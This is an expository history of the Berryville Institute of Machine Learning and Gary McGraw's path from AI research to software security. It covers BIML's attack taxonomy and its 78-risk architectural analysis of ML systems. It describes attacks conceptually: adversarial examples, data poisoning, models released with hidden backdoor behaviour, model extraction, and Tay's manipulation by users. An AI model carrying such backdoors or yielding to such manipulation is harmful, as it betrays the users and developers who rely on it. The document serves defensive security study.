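# The Founding of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning

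## Gary McGraw's work in AI and software security before 2019

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a small nonprofit research group in Berryville, Virginia, that studies how to design machine learning systems to withstand attack. Machine learning (ML) is a way of building software that learns its behavior from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Gary McGraw, a computer scientist who had worked on the security of ordinary software for more than two decades, founded BIML with three colleagues in 2019.

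McGraw's field, software security, is about designing and building software to withstand attack. In *Technology Transfer*, McGraw (2011) contrasts this with the older habit of leaving software as it is and putting a barrier, such as a firewall, between it and attackers. The institute took most of its methods from software security, but McGraw's interest in AI came first.

### From philosophy to Letter Spirit

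McGraw told IEEE, the engineers' professional society, that he taught himself to program at 15 on an Apple II his parents bought in 1981. He then studied philosophy at the University of Virginia. He told Samarrai (2017), in *Q&A*, that a philosophy class on computers and minds led him to *The Mind's I*, a book co-edited by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He invited Hofstadter to speak on campus, saw a run of Copycat, Melanie Mitchell's program for making analogies, and decided to do a doctorate with Hofstadter at Indiana University. He finished it in 1995, with a dual degree in computer science and cognitive science.

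The dissertation was about Letter Spirit, a program for designing typefaces. People who see three or four letters of an unfamiliar typeface can usually sketch a plausible version of the rest. They have to recognize the letters first, however odd the shapes, and then work out the style well enough to apply it to letters that may share almost no strokes with the ones they saw. Letter Spirit was an attempt to get a computer to do this. In a 2024 interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX, McGraw described the task as looking at a few letters, figuring out the style and designing the others to match. To keep the problem small, the program used only "gridfonts", alphabets whose letters consist of short line segments on a fixed grid. The dissertation's full title, *Letter Spirit (part one): Emergent High-Level Perception of Letters Using Fluid Concepts*, emphasizes perceiving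 the letters, the first half of the task. Even that took a lot of computing, and McGraw recalls running the code many hundreds of times on machines all over the university, which annoyed the people using them.

He also worked on neural networks, the technique behind most of today's machine learning. In a neural network, many simple units pass signals through connections, and training adjusts the strength of those connections until the network gives the right outputs. McGraw told Farrow that his first publication, in 1989, was on a "fully recurrent" network that he based on the mathematics of Ronald Williams and David Zipser. Signals in a recurrent network loop back, so the network's response to an input also depends on earlier inputs. McGraw's 2026 curriculum vitae (CV) also lists papers from his Indiana years on genetic algorithms, reasoning from stored cases and an autonomous vehicle, but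 none of these papers concerned security.

### Looking for buffer overflows

In the fall of 1995 McGraw became a research scientist at Reliable Software Technologies, a Virginia company that later renamed itself Cigital. The company started in 1992 and at first relied entirely on federal research grants from agencies including NASA and DARPA, the defense research agency. "I didn't know diddly-squat about security then," McGraw told Farrow of his early days there. The subtitle of a 1996 paper he wrote with his colleague Anup Ghosh, "An Outsider's Perspective", supports this.

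The company had a DARPA grant to find buffer overflows automatically. A buffer is a fixed-size stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data such as a user's name. The programming languages C and C++ let a program copy a 500-character name into a 100-character buffer. The extra characters overwrite the neighboring memory, which may include the record of what the program should do next. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can take over the program. McGraw dates this grant to 1995 from memory. The DARPA contracts he lists in his CV and in *Technology Transfer* have numbers from 1997 onward, though an earlier one could easily have been in someone else's name.

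The researchers began with dynamic analysis, which means running a program and watching what it does. One technique was fault injection, which meant deliberately corrupting something in a running program to see whether anything dangerous followed. McGraw also drew on his AI background, using genetic algorithms with Christoph Michael and others to generate inputs for testing software. These algorithms search for better solutions by keeping and recombining the best ones so far.

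Dynamic analysis can only catch what happens during the test. Static analysis examines the source code without running it, so it can look at parts of the program that no test ever reaches. The DARPA work ended up using static analysis, and the first result released outside the lab was a tool called ITS4. McGraw's colleague John Viega (2000) announced it in *ITS4 software security scanner*, a message sent on February 21, 2000 to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security holes. He described it as something he had "put together". ITS4 scanned C and C++ code and flagged every call to a function in its database of dangerous ones.

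One example is strcpy, the standard C function for copying text, which copies until the text ends without checking whether there is room. UC Davis' *ITS4*, a description by the university's computer security laboratory, shows a bare call to strcpy that ITS4 would mark as high risk. The call alone doesn't show whether there is a vulnerability, because that depends on the length of the text and the size of the buffer, which are both determined elsewhere in the program. ITS4 did a little further checking to rank the danger. But it never built a parse tree, the structured version of a program that a compiler works from, so it could not really analyze how one line affected another, and a person still had to review the flagged lines and decide whether they were vulnerabilities.

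The paper on ITS4, by Viega, McGraw and two others, won a best paper award at a security conference that December. In *Technology Transfer*, McGraw calls ITS4 the world's first security scanner for C and C++, but also "far too simple for industrial use" and little better than a text search. Its successor in the lab, Mjolner, analyzed the structure of the code. Cigital renamed it SourceScope and tried to sell it, but failed because ordinary developers could not use it; only Cigital's own consultants could put up with its quirks. In 2003 the venture capitalist Ted Schlein approached McGraw, and Cigital licensed the technology to a start-up with four employees that became Fortify. Fortify's engineers took it apart and spent years turning it into a usable product, and HP bought the company in September 2010.

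McGraw told Farrow that static analysis for code "came directly out of a few DARPA grants". That is a fair account of where Fortify's tool came from, but it gives the grants far too much credit for static analysis in general, because C programmers had been using a static checker, lint, since the late 1970s. Cigital's researchers used the method to find security holes and then moved it out of the lab, which took over a decade and a great deal of outside funding.

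### The case against "penetrate and patch"

In the 1990s, most companies looked for security flaws in released systems rather than in source code. *Testing for security during development* (McGraw, 1998) describes how they waited until a system was out, hired a "tiger team" to break into it, and patched whatever hole the team had used. The paper is subtitled "why we should scrap penetrate-and-patch", and McGraw had already made the same case under the same title at a conference in June 1997.

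Patching a security hole removes one of an unknown number. It doesn't change how the company writes software, so its next system will probably have the same kinds of holes. McGraw wanted developers to analyze security-critical code while they were still writing it, using techniques that had already worked in software safety, the field that tries to keep software from causing accidents. His argument depends on the premise that most security violations start as mistakes in development, which he presented in 1998 as a "generally held belief" rather than a finding backed by data.

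He was not alone in this complaint. University of Maryland's *Vulnerability Research* page reports that a panel at a 1998 security conference reviewed 25 years of progress and concluded that "penetrate and patch" was still the state of the art. The Maryland researchers were disappointed, but they thought patching known holes promptly gave reasonable protection. They objected that people usually don't apply patches promptly.

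By 2002 McGraw had added a business argument. McGraw (2002) cites figures from the defense contractor TRW that put the cost of fixing a defect at over $10,000 during testing or maintenance and under $1,500 early on. McGraw rounds this difference up to an order of magnitude, but it is closer to a factor of seven. The figures also cover software defects in general, so they don't establish that security holes follow the same pattern, though they may well.

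The objection that mattered most for McGraw's later work was to treating a passed security test as evidence of security. Writing in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's in 2006, he criticized "canned" security tests, which run a stock set of attacks against a program from outside without regard to how it works. Failing such a test shows that a program is in terrible shape, but its owner learns almost nothing from a pass, because the test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include. McGraw never wanted to abolish such testing, and his own recommended process includes penetration testing.

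### Building security in

McGraw called the alternative "building security in". The idea grew out of two books on Java security that he wrote with the computer scientist Edward Felten. Java's designers were superb engineers but had still made security mistakes, and McGraw wondered where they could have learned to avoid them. "The answer was nowhere," he told Farrow. So he and Viega wrote *Building Secure Software* (2001), and McGraw followed it with *Software Security: Building Security In* (2006).

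The 2006 book describes a set of "touchpoints", each of which attaches a security practice to something developers produce anyway. Developers write abuse cases, which describe what an attacker would try to make the software do, alongside the requirements. They also analyze the design for risks and review the code with a static analysis tool. Because the touchpoints attach to documents and code, a company can use them however it organizes its work. Microsoft and the volunteer group OWASP had rival methods, and McGraw readily acknowledges that the three share most of their advice.

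The two most important practices are code review and architectural risk analysis, a part-by-part review of a system's design. McGraw recommends both because software goes wrong in two ways. A bug is a mistake in the code, like a call to strcpy with no check on length. A programmer can find it by reading the line and usually fix it by changing the line. A flaw is a mistake in the design, which McGraw looks for with architectural risk analysis. For example, a shop's server might accept whatever price the customer's computer reports for an item. Every line of code may do exactly what the designers intended, and a customer can still buy a television for a dollar. A scanner that looks for dangerous function calls won't find this flaw, because it doesn't involve any. Black Duck's *Static analysis for security* presents code review as a way to catch "implementation bugs" and ranks it alongside architectural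 risk analysis.

Code review caught on more easily of the two. *Technology Transfer* gives two reasons: every project has code to review, and tools can do part of the work. McGraw adds that every project should have an architecture too, but calls that "a topic for another article". He returned to the topic in 2014, when he helped found a center for secure design at the IEEE Computer Society. The center's first report listed ten common design flaws and how to avoid them.

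### Measuring what companies do

By the late 2000s many companies had software security programs, but there was little evidence about what those programs did. McGraw has long complained that commercial security relies on conviction; "Faith-based security is folly," he told IEEE. According to RSA Conference's *Gary McGraw* profile, he invented the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) with Sammy Migues and Brian Chess. Cigital first released the model in 2009. It catalogs what real companies have been observed doing to secure their software, and a company can compare its own activities with the catalog. The 2011 version described 109 activities, based on more than 40 company programs. The ninth version drew on 120 programs, at firms including Bank of America, Cisco and Johnson & Johnson, according to *Science*, a page on McGraw's personal website.

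BSIMM measures practices, and a high score does not mean that a company's software is secure. This follows from the argument in Dr. Dobb's. If failing a test reveals a problem but passing one is hardly any evidence of security, then no number of test results can measure security. An outsider can, however, find out whether a company reviews its code before release.

Because BSIMM only counts the activities that firms do, it can't show that any of them work. Even an activity that most of the 120 firms do could be a waste of time. Finding out would require data on how often the firms' software was broken into, which BSIMM doesn't supply. Cigital also made its money by selling help with the sorts of activities that BSIMM counted. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to want the missing data.

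### The sale of Cigital and McGraw's departure

McGraw became Cigital's chief technology officer in 2001 and joined its board in 2004. The company grew to about 500 people. In November 2016, Synopsys agreed to buy Cigital and Codiscope, a spin-off that sold security tools, as Lennon reported in *Synopsys to Acquire Code Testing Firm Cigital*. Synopsys mainly made software for designing computer chips, but it had been expanding into software testing through acquisitions, and had paid roughly $375 million for Coverity, a code analysis company, in 2014. It did not disclose the price it paid for Cigital. Synopsys (2016) announced the completion of the purchase on November 30.

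McGraw stayed on as vice president of security technology, and in January 2018 Synopsys named him to a new technical advisory board for its software security business (Synopsys, 2018). He resigned in January 2019, after 23 years at Cigital and Synopsys, according to the *Business* page of his website, which links to an official statement dated December 11, 2018. Silver Bullet, the monthly security podcast he had hosted since 2006, ended its original run in December 2018.

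McGraw probably left Synopsys in January 2019, rather than in the spring, as his CV has it. The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*, an interview from later that year, also dates his retirement to January. The CV is unreliable on dates elsewhere, since it lists him as running BIML from 2016, three years before the institute existed.

BSIMM stayed with Synopsys. McGraw writes on the *Science* page that the company has "improperly continued" the project without him, but he doesn't say there what was improper.

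## The founding of the institute in 2019 and how the group works

The Parallax, which interviewed McGraw around June 2019, reported that he and three associates had created BIML that January, the month he retired from Synopsys. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by McGraw (2023), also gives January, but his CV lists him as co-founder and chief executive from spring 2019.

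The CV also dates his departure from Synopsys to the spring, so both dates may be a few months late. Or four people may have started reading papers together in January and not set up an institute until the spring. The earliest item on BIML's results page, a classification of attacks on machine learning, is dated May, so they were at work by then.

The institute's name is partly a joke. The founders modeled it on the name of the Santa Fe Institute, a well-known center in New Mexico for research on complex systems, though their own group had four people and was based in a Virginia town of a few thousand. The logo is a cow with a large blotch on its side in the shape of Clarke County, where Berryville is.

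### The four founders

McGraw brought the security experience and a knowledge of neural networks that was about 30 years old. The other three were Harold Figueroa, Victor Shepardson and Richie Bonett.

Figueroa studied applied mathematics at Cornell. According to his Lawfare author biography, *Harold Figueroa*, his research and teaching there covered image and signal processing, numerical optimization, epidemiology and ecology. He then developed widely used software at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology for monitoring the environment through sound, and later directed machine intelligence research for intelligence applications. The Org's directory entry, *Harold Figueroa*, lists him as director of data sciences at Ntrepid, a security company in Herndon, Virginia, where his job was to bring advances in machine learning and the language sciences into the company's products.

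Shepardson also worked at Ntrepid. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019), the magazine article that introduced the institute, lists both Ntrepid and BIML as affiliations for him and Figueroa. He is probably also the musician and former machine learning engineer in MWM Berlin's speaker biography *Victor Shepardson*. That Shepardson studied computer science and computer music and is now finishing doctoral research on new musical instruments at the University of Iceland. The biography doesn't mention BIML, so the match isn't certain.

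Bonett grew up in Berryville. In 2019 he was at the College of William & Mary, and he had already worked on static analysis, McGraw's old subject. In *Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation*, Bonett, Kafle and colleagues (2018) looked for mistakes in the tools that search Android apps for security problems. They planted known problems in an app and ran a tool on it. If the tool missed some of them, they could work out what was wrong with it. Ecosyste.ms' *Muse*, a copy of the project's public description, credits Bonett with writing the original program as part of a software engineering course. By 2024 he was a security engineer at Verisign, which runs the .com registry.

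Figueroa and Shepardson worked at Ntrepid, and McGraw probably met them through the company, since he chaired its technical advisory board from 2016 to 2020. When Ntrepid announced the five-member board, it said his deep industry connections made him a perfect choice to chair it and help recruit the others. The Parallax places BIML's founding after a meeting of Ntrepid's board, though it seems to mean the advisory board. McGraw didn't tell The Parallax or Farrow how he met his co-founders. Bonett has no known tie to Ntrepid and more likely met McGraw through Berryville, since McGraw lives nearby.

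At the start, at least two of the four had jobs elsewhere. Figueroa had moved to BIML full-time by 2024, while McGraw still described himself as "officially retired".

### Why they started

McGraw told Farrow that when he retired, he wondered what was going on in machine learning "30 years later" and how people could claim so much progress. So the group started reading recent papers.

The founders were not very impressed by recent progress in machine learning. In the 2019 article, they describe it as sophisticated associative learning that uses algorithms from the past 30 years. They credit much of its recent success to faster processors and far larger data sets. This is too dismissive. Computing power and data mattered enormously, but researchers had also developed new designs, including the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and underlies today's language models.

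The group also concluded, McGraw recalled, that the people writing about deep neural networks "don't know anything about security" and that somebody had to write something down. This gave the institute its purpose. McGraw told Farrow in 2024 that those writers were "still clueless".

That is unfair to many researchers. The founders' own article cites a 2018 talk by the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot at the eleventh workshop on AI and security. In print, McGraw and colleagues make the narrower and more plausible complaint that most earlier work dealt either with particular attacks on running systems or with keeping a finished system safe in operation. Papernot had applied a famous list of security principles from the 1970s to machine learning, but the founders thought even he had not gone far enough into how engineers design these systems.

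### The comparison with the early 1990s

McGraw told The Parallax that people were using machine learning for all sorts of things without really thinking about security as they built it, which reminded him of software in the early 1990s. His comparison depends on the claim that machine learning systems are software. He said people treat them as black boxes, but engineers assemble them from parts, and each part can carry risks.

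*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) describes the early days of software security, when hackers kept exposing bugs, the press covered each exploit excitedly, and companies settled into the "penetrate and patch" routine that McGraw attacked in the 1990s. The founders saw the same pattern starting in machine learning. McGraw's example for The Parallax was a stop sign that a researcher had altered with tape so that a self-driving car's vision system misread it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. An engineer could train the system to handle that arrangement of tape but would still not know how it would respond to a different one.

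The parallel holds better for habits than for details. Hackers in the 1990s were breaking into real systems, whereas the 2020 report calls the attacks on machine learning "theoretical". When The Parallax asked McGraw about actual hacking incidents, he talked about academic papers. There had been at least one real case by then. In 2016, internet users fed Microsoft's chatbot Tay so much abuse that it started producing bigoted messages. But machine learning had seen nothing like the number of break-ins that eventually persuaded companies to take software security seriously.

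Repairing a machine learning system is also a different problem. Its behavior comes from its training data, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct, as there is with a buffer overflow. McGraw seems to have seen this early, since he told The Parallax that the existing papers on attacks didn't address how to fix these systems, "or if they're even fixable". If they aren't, patching is an even worse strategy than it was for software, which strengthens the case for thinking about design early. But it also means the remedies McGraw knew from software might not work.

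He was hopeful anyway. He said that in 2000 he couldn't convince anyone that software security was a good idea, but by 2019 it was an industry.

### Security of ML and ML for security

The founders state their mission as a question: "how do we secure ML systems proactively while we are designing and building them?" They also want to know what happens when an engineer puts a machine learning system inside a larger system. The 2020 report describes the mission as helping engineers and researchers secure these systems. A later announcement also calls spreading the word about machine learning risks an important part of the mission. Lynn (2021) reposted it in *Introducing a BIML University Scholar* when the institute took on three college and high school interns.

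BIML works on the "security of ML", which means protecting machine learning systems themselves, for instance by making it hard for a spammer to word a message so that a spam filter lets it through. It leaves "ML for security" to others. That means using machine learning to protect something else, as a spam filter protects an inbox. One product can raise both issues, and McGraw and colleagues complain that some researchers have confused matters by treating them together. The distinction matters to buyers because a company can spend a lot on security products that use AI and do nothing to secure its own AI.

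The institute is also particular about what to call its field. Many researchers call it "adversarial machine learning" or "adversarial AI", but McGraw prefers "machine learning security" because he thinks a design can be risky without any adversary. One well-known image classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but learned to rely on snow in the background. The researchers had picked the training photos to cause this mistake, but an engineer could easily cause the same mistake by accident. Such a system can fail without an attack, though anyone who learns about the snow can also fool it deliberately.

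The founders write in the 2020 report that "no system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure." That's true, but if a risk needs no attacker, almost any defect in a machine learning system can count as a security problem, and it becomes hard to separate security from ordinary good engineering. The founders acknowledge that many of the risks they list have as much to do with solid engineering as with stopping attacks.

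### Papers on Fridays

The institute's members began in 2019 by reviewing published research on machine learning security, and they have kept reading since. They meet on Fridays to discuss scientific papers, usually a few new ones.

After reading a paper, the group adds it to an annotated bibliography on its website, along with the group's opinion of the work. By 2024 the list had hundreds of entries. McGraw told Farrow that people complained they couldn't read 300 papers and asked which ones to start with, so the group keeps a "top five".

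In mid-2019 the group was still catching up on the field's literature. McGraw told The Parallax that they had "thought of a new attack", in which someone publishes an open-source model that works well but also does something unexpected that the attacker built in. Tianyu Gu and two colleagues had described essentially this attack in a 2017 paper, *BadNets*, which McGraw cites in his 2023 slides.

The group's reading occasionally leads to a major report. McGraw's CV lists three, from January 2020, January 2024 and May 2026. The founders write in the first that they "mostly did this work" for themselves, to organize their own thinking, though they expected it to help machine learning engineers and security specialists too. The group has also produced shorter pieces and a video series, *BIML in the Barn*, and it now sponsors McGraw's revived Silver Bullet Security Podcast.

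This way of working is cheap compared with what the big AI companies do. McGraw told Farrow that a researcher who wanted to know how a different data set would change a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would have to build a second model, at a cost of over $100 million. Only people "with very deep pockets" can consider that. A handful of people can read papers and analyze a design for far less, but they depend on experiments that others have run and on what the companies disclose.

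They also publish the major reports themselves. McGraw learned new subjects by publishing sets of peer-reviewed papers on them, first as a graduate student and again when he moved into security. He writes on his website that the world has changed since then, "and so have I". His CV lists the three BIML reports under industry and technical reports, separately from his journal articles. Readers therefore can't rely on journal referees to have caught mistakes and have to check the reasoning and references themselves.

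The institute's publications are easy to get. The 2020 report has a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy, adapt or sell it, as long as they credit the authors and release any adapted version on the same terms. McGraw had released work this way before, including BSIMM and the 2014 list of design flaws from the IEEE center. But the 2019 magazine article carries an ordinary IEEE copyright, and readers at first had to register to get the 2026 report. McGraw announced in a post carried by Pulse Augur, a news aggregator, that the report is free, under Creative Commons and "no longer reg walled".

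## The first research program, May 2019 to January 2020

The institute's first publication, in May 2019, was a taxonomy of known attacks on machine learning systems. The founders sorted attacks by what each attack does and which part of the system it targets. A manipulation attack changes how the system behaves, and an extraction attack gets secret information out of it. Either kind can target the system's input, its training data or the model itself, which makes six categories.

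| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Wording a spam email so that a filter lets it through | Working out a patient's medical details from the drug dose a model recommends |
| Training data | Publishing bogus data to sway a financial forecast | Finding out whether a model's training data included a certain person's record |
| Model | Giving away a model with hidden bad behavior | Copying a company's private model by sending it many queries |

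McGraw and colleagues presented the taxonomy in the article that introduced the institute, published in IEEE's magazine *Computer* in August 2019. They found that researchers wrote about input manipulation far more than any other attack and had hardly any examples of model manipulation. The founders thought model manipulation deserved more attention because developers so often build on models that strangers give away. Sorting attacks by target also avoided confusing terms such as "model inversion", which researchers used both for recovering a secret input and for recovering training data.

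*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), an October draft for the US standards agency NIST, set out a more elaborate scheme that also covered defenses and the consequences of attacks. BIML's founders called it helpful but thought their own six categories were easier for practitioners to use.

### Why a list of attacks was not enough

McGraw told The Parallax that the work on attacks was important but "really doesn't get to the design aspect". A list of known attacks, like the canned security tests he had criticized in 2006, covers only what somebody has already thought of.

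Attacks are also a poor guide to what an engineer should change. McGraw and colleagues describe an attack as a coordinated exploit of a set of risks, so several attacks can exploit the same weakness. Suppose a system reports a confidence score with each answer. An attacker can watch the score while adjusting a malicious input until it works, or collect many scores and use them to infer things about the training data. The taxonomy puts these attacks in different categories, but both exploit the same design decision. Hiding the scores would help against both, but it would also leave honest users unable to tell a solid answer from a guess. The taxonomy doesn't help a designer weigh that tradeoff.

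The August article also offered a hypothesis about why these systems were so easy to fool. Engineers usually test a system on examples held back from the same collection as its training data. A good score doesn't guarantee good performance on other kinds of input, which attackers are free to choose. The founders suspected that systems were learning irrelevant detail along with the useful signal, so that a little noise added to a picture of a turtle could make a system classify it as a rifle. They suggested checking whether each input resembled the training data, and removing irrelevant variation before the model processed it. Under the heading "Wild speculation", they compared this to the way human hearing ignores very high and very low frequencies. The January 2020 report includes several risks related to representation, but no experiment that tests the hypothesis.

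### Analyzing a generic system

The article promised an architectural risk analysis, the design review that McGraw had long recommended for ordinary software. In such a review, analysts draw a diagram of a system's parts and the information that flows between them. They then ask what could go wrong with each part, rank the risks and look for ways to reduce them.

McGraw's touchpoints for ordinary software put this kind of review second, after code review, but for machine learning he started with it. He explained in Dark Reading's *Expert Insights* that the data accounted for "60% or more" of the security risk, with the algorithms, source code and everything else making up the rest. He doesn't explain where the 60% came from, so it's best read as "most". If it's even roughly right, it would make little sense to start with the code.

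The founders appear to have finished version 1.0 of their analysis on January 13, 2020, the date on its cover, and BIML gives January 20 as the publication date. Six outsiders had commented on drafts, including Melanie Mitchell, whose Copycat program had helped draw McGraw into AI when he was a student.

The founders analyzed a generic machine learning system with nine components, reasoning that its risks would "almost certainly apply" to any specific system, though they write that every real system deserves its own analysis. To show how the components correspond to a real product, they used Google's Neural Machine Translation system, which ran Google Translate at the time.

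| Component | In Google's translation system | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Google's internal data, including Wikipedia articles and news | 13 |
| Dataset assembly | Matching sentences in two languages and splitting words into pieces | 8 |
| Datasets | A training set and a test set of sentence pairs | 7 |
| Learning algorithm | Neural networks that read one language and write another | 11 |
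| Evaluation | Scoring translations of the test set | 7 |
| Inputs | A sentence to translate | 5 |
| Model | The trained network, with millions of learned values | 5 |
| Inference algorithm | The working translator that people use as Google Translate | 6 |
| Outputs | The translated sentence | 7 |

The founders say that considering the risks for each component is then "a straightforward exercise that should yield fruit", but they mostly leave it to the reader. The exercise does produce some useful warnings. In dataset assembly, one risk is that careless text conversion strips out accents, so that the Spanish *año* (year) becomes *ano* (anus). In evaluation, they warn against judging language systems by shallow word counts. Google relied on BLEU, a standard score that measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. A translator could score well on BLEU and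 still reverse the meaning of a sentence by dropping the word "not".

The boundaries between components are sometimes unclear. The founders assigned much of Google's training process for the networks to the evaluation component, though it seems to belong with the learning algorithm. An engineer who files a step under the wrong component will read the wrong list of risks.

### The 78 risks and the top ten

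Each risk's label gives its component, number and a short name. For example, data:1:poisoning is the first risk for datasets. The founders say they rank the risks within each component, but don't explain how, and they give no estimates of likelihood or cost. Each component is followed by a list of "controls", measures that might reduce some of its risks. Many risks have no control of their own.

The report's total of 78 includes ten risks that belong to the system as a whole, such as users trusting its answers too much. In his 2022 slides, McGraw assigns the other 68 to the components. But the report lists 79 risks, because two different risks for the inference algorithm share the number 3.

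From the full list, the founders picked what they considered the ten most important risks:

1. **Adversarial examples:** an attacker makes a small change to an input that causes a wrong answer.
2. **Data poisoning:** an attacker tampers with the training data.
3. **Online system manipulation:** an attacker gradually retrains a system that keeps learning while in use.
4. **Transfer learning attack:** a developer builds on an existing model that is compromised or unsuitable.
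5. **Data confidentiality:** an attacker extracts sensitive data that the model absorbed in training.
6. **Data trustworthiness:** the data come from unreliable sources or faulty sensors.
7. **Reproducibility:** researchers describe a system so poorly that nobody can repeat their results.
8. **Overfitting:** a system memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones.
9. **Encoding integrity:** the way engineers select or process data biases the model.
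10. **Output integrity:** an attacker gets between the system and its users and changes the answers.

Some of these are deliberate attacks, and others are design flaws, which the founders describe as emerging when "engineers with good intentions screw things up". Poisoning is an attack, overfitting is a flaw, and untrustworthy data could be either. Flaws also make attacks easier, since a system that has memorized its training examples may make mistakes on inputs only slightly different from them.

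In one of the founders' examples, a program for telling cats from dogs has a flaw that a list of attacks wouldn't have warned its designers about. The designers include the technical information that cameras attach to photos, hoping to improve accuracy. But the dog pictures happen to be high-resolution stock photos, while the cat pictures mostly come from Facebook memes. Much like the husky classifier that relied on snow, the program learns to recognize stock photos, and it will probably pass its tests if the test pictures come from the same places.

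The founders put adversarial examples first in the top ten. This is a little surprising, because they call data the most important aspect of securing these systems and complain that adversarial examples get a disproportionate share of attention.

### How a translator can learn from its own mistakes

Looping is the risk that a model's output will come back as its training data. The founders list it under raw data, as raw:8:looping, and it is the risk they themselves connect to Google Translate. Someone translates an English web page into French with Google Translate and posts the result. Google later collects both versions from the web as if they were one page published in two languages. Their sentences are matched up in a dataset, and the learning algorithm treats the French as the correct translation. If the translator got an idiom wrong, the next version is trained on an example of that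 mistake. People post the new version's translations too, and the mistake spreads.

Evaluation might not catch this. If some of the machine-made sentence pairs end up in the test set, the translator will get credit for repeating its own errors.

In describing the risk, the founders say this is "rumored" to have happened in Google Translate's early days, but in the matching control they say it "once happened". They cite no source for either statement. They advise looking for loops and avoiding them, but admit that loops can arise without the engineer's knowledge when both the data and the output are public. Avoiding this loop would require recognizing machine-translated text, and they don't suggest how to do that.

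In 2020 looping was eighth of the 13 raw-data risks and didn't make the overall top ten. The institute emphasized it much more in its 2024 report on language models.

### Security principles from the 1970s

Part Two of the report offers ten general principles, which the founders hoped would help even against unknown attacks that no list of risks could include. They credit the principles to a classic paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, which they date to 1972 in the text and, correctly, to 1975 in the references. But they took the ten from *Building Secure Software*, in which Viega and McGraw had adapted Saltzer and Schroeder's list. Some of the principles, such as "promote privacy", weren't in the 1975 paper.

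Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it. A model that has finished learning no longer needs its training data, so its designers should cut off its access. That might be enough in ordinary software, but the founders point out that the model still carries traces of the data, and an attacker may be able to extract some of them with carefully chosen questions.

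The principle "secure the weakest link" also applies differently to machine learning. A security engineer would normally examine the public interface closely, but if a system learns from public data, an attacker may find it easier to corrupt that data before training starts. Securing the interface would do little to prevent this.

The founders concede that machine learning by nature "seems to defy" the principle "Keep it simple", and that adding layers of defense complicates a system further. They advise choosing algorithms that engineers understand, which is sensible but rules out much of what made machine learning popular.

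### How people received it

The trade press covered the report in February 2020. McGraw said in Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* that "identifying the risks is more than half the battle". That was optimistic, since he had wondered the year before whether these systems were fixable at all. In June, IEEE's *Computer* published a shorter version, *The Top 10 Risks of Machine Learning Security* (2020). Kang's *Security*, a set of university lecture slides, soon listed the article as required reading.

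The most detailed response came from Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known book on threat modeling, his preferred name for this kind of analysis. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* (2020), he called the report an important step toward systematic security analysis of machine learning. He thought the system-wide risks complemented the component lists well and that the founders showed a nuanced understanding of their principles. He also noted that tying risks to parts of a design was unusual.

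His main complaint was that the risks were hard to tell apart. He couldn't see which problems belonged under the confidentiality of raw data and which under its storage. Many risks, such as tampering with inputs, appeared repeatedly, which made the list feel redundant. He added that also analyzing the data flows between components would have reduced the overlap but increased the redundancy.

He also found the entries too dissimilar. Some were things an attacker might do, some were things that might go wrong, and some, like legal trouble, were consequences. A few names puzzled him, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering with data.

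Shostack is right about the repetition. Looping alone appears three times, under raw data, inputs and outputs, and the third entry mostly repeats the second. The report's 78 entries therefore describe fewer than 78 distinct risks. He saw these as usability problems rather than fatal flaws, and suggested testing the report on its intended readers. He guessed that specialists in machine learning security would get more out of it than ordinary engineers or security staff.

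He also wondered how people would use the list. He compared it with STRIDE, a widely used prompt whose letters stand for six kinds of threat, such as spoofing and tampering. A team can go through STRIDE in a meeting, but working through 78 risks looked like a much longer project. He concluded that the report was more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing one, though somebody could build a tool from it.

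Shostack asked the founders to tie the top ten to the longer list, then added an apology when he saw that they already had. He also treated the ten system-wide risks as separate from the 78, but the total reaches 78 only if they're included. The founders don't seem to have published a reply. They took up his suggestion to name the lists, and the institute adopted "BIML-78", a term he coined in the review.

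### The contrast with Microsoft

Microsoft was working on the same problem. Shostack had reviewed its documents a month earlier, in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), and counted 11 kinds of attack and six kinds of accidental failure. So Microsoft, like BIML, recognized that systems can fail without an attacker, but it organized its work by type of failure rather than by system component, as BIML did.

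Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* offers more practical fixes, describing defenses that the company was already using in its products. Many of BIML's controls are closer to "protect your data sources if you can". But Shostack worried that Microsoft's heavy use of review questions implied a security adviser turning up at the end of a project. He was also surprised that Microsoft's guidance contained so little about bias, which BIML put first among its system-wide risks. Microsoft's guidance would probably have been more useful to a team about to release a product, and BIML's to a team still choosing its data.

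Microsoft could also tell its own engineers what to do. According to Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, the company used its classification to change its security development process across the organization. BIML had no engineers to instruct, so its analysis would make a system safer only if someone else chose to use it.

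## Funding, independence and the move to language models, 2021 to 2026

As far as an outsider can tell, BIML had little money and no engineers. McGraw's website describes it as a Virginia 501(c)(3), the US tax status for charitable, educational and scientific nonprofits. Gifts to such a group are tax-deductible, and the people who run it can't keep its profits.

Public sources name only one donor, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommended a $150,000 grant for research on machine learning security led by McGraw. Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy's team on potential risks from advanced AI. The team's stated reason was that it hoped the research would help advance the field.

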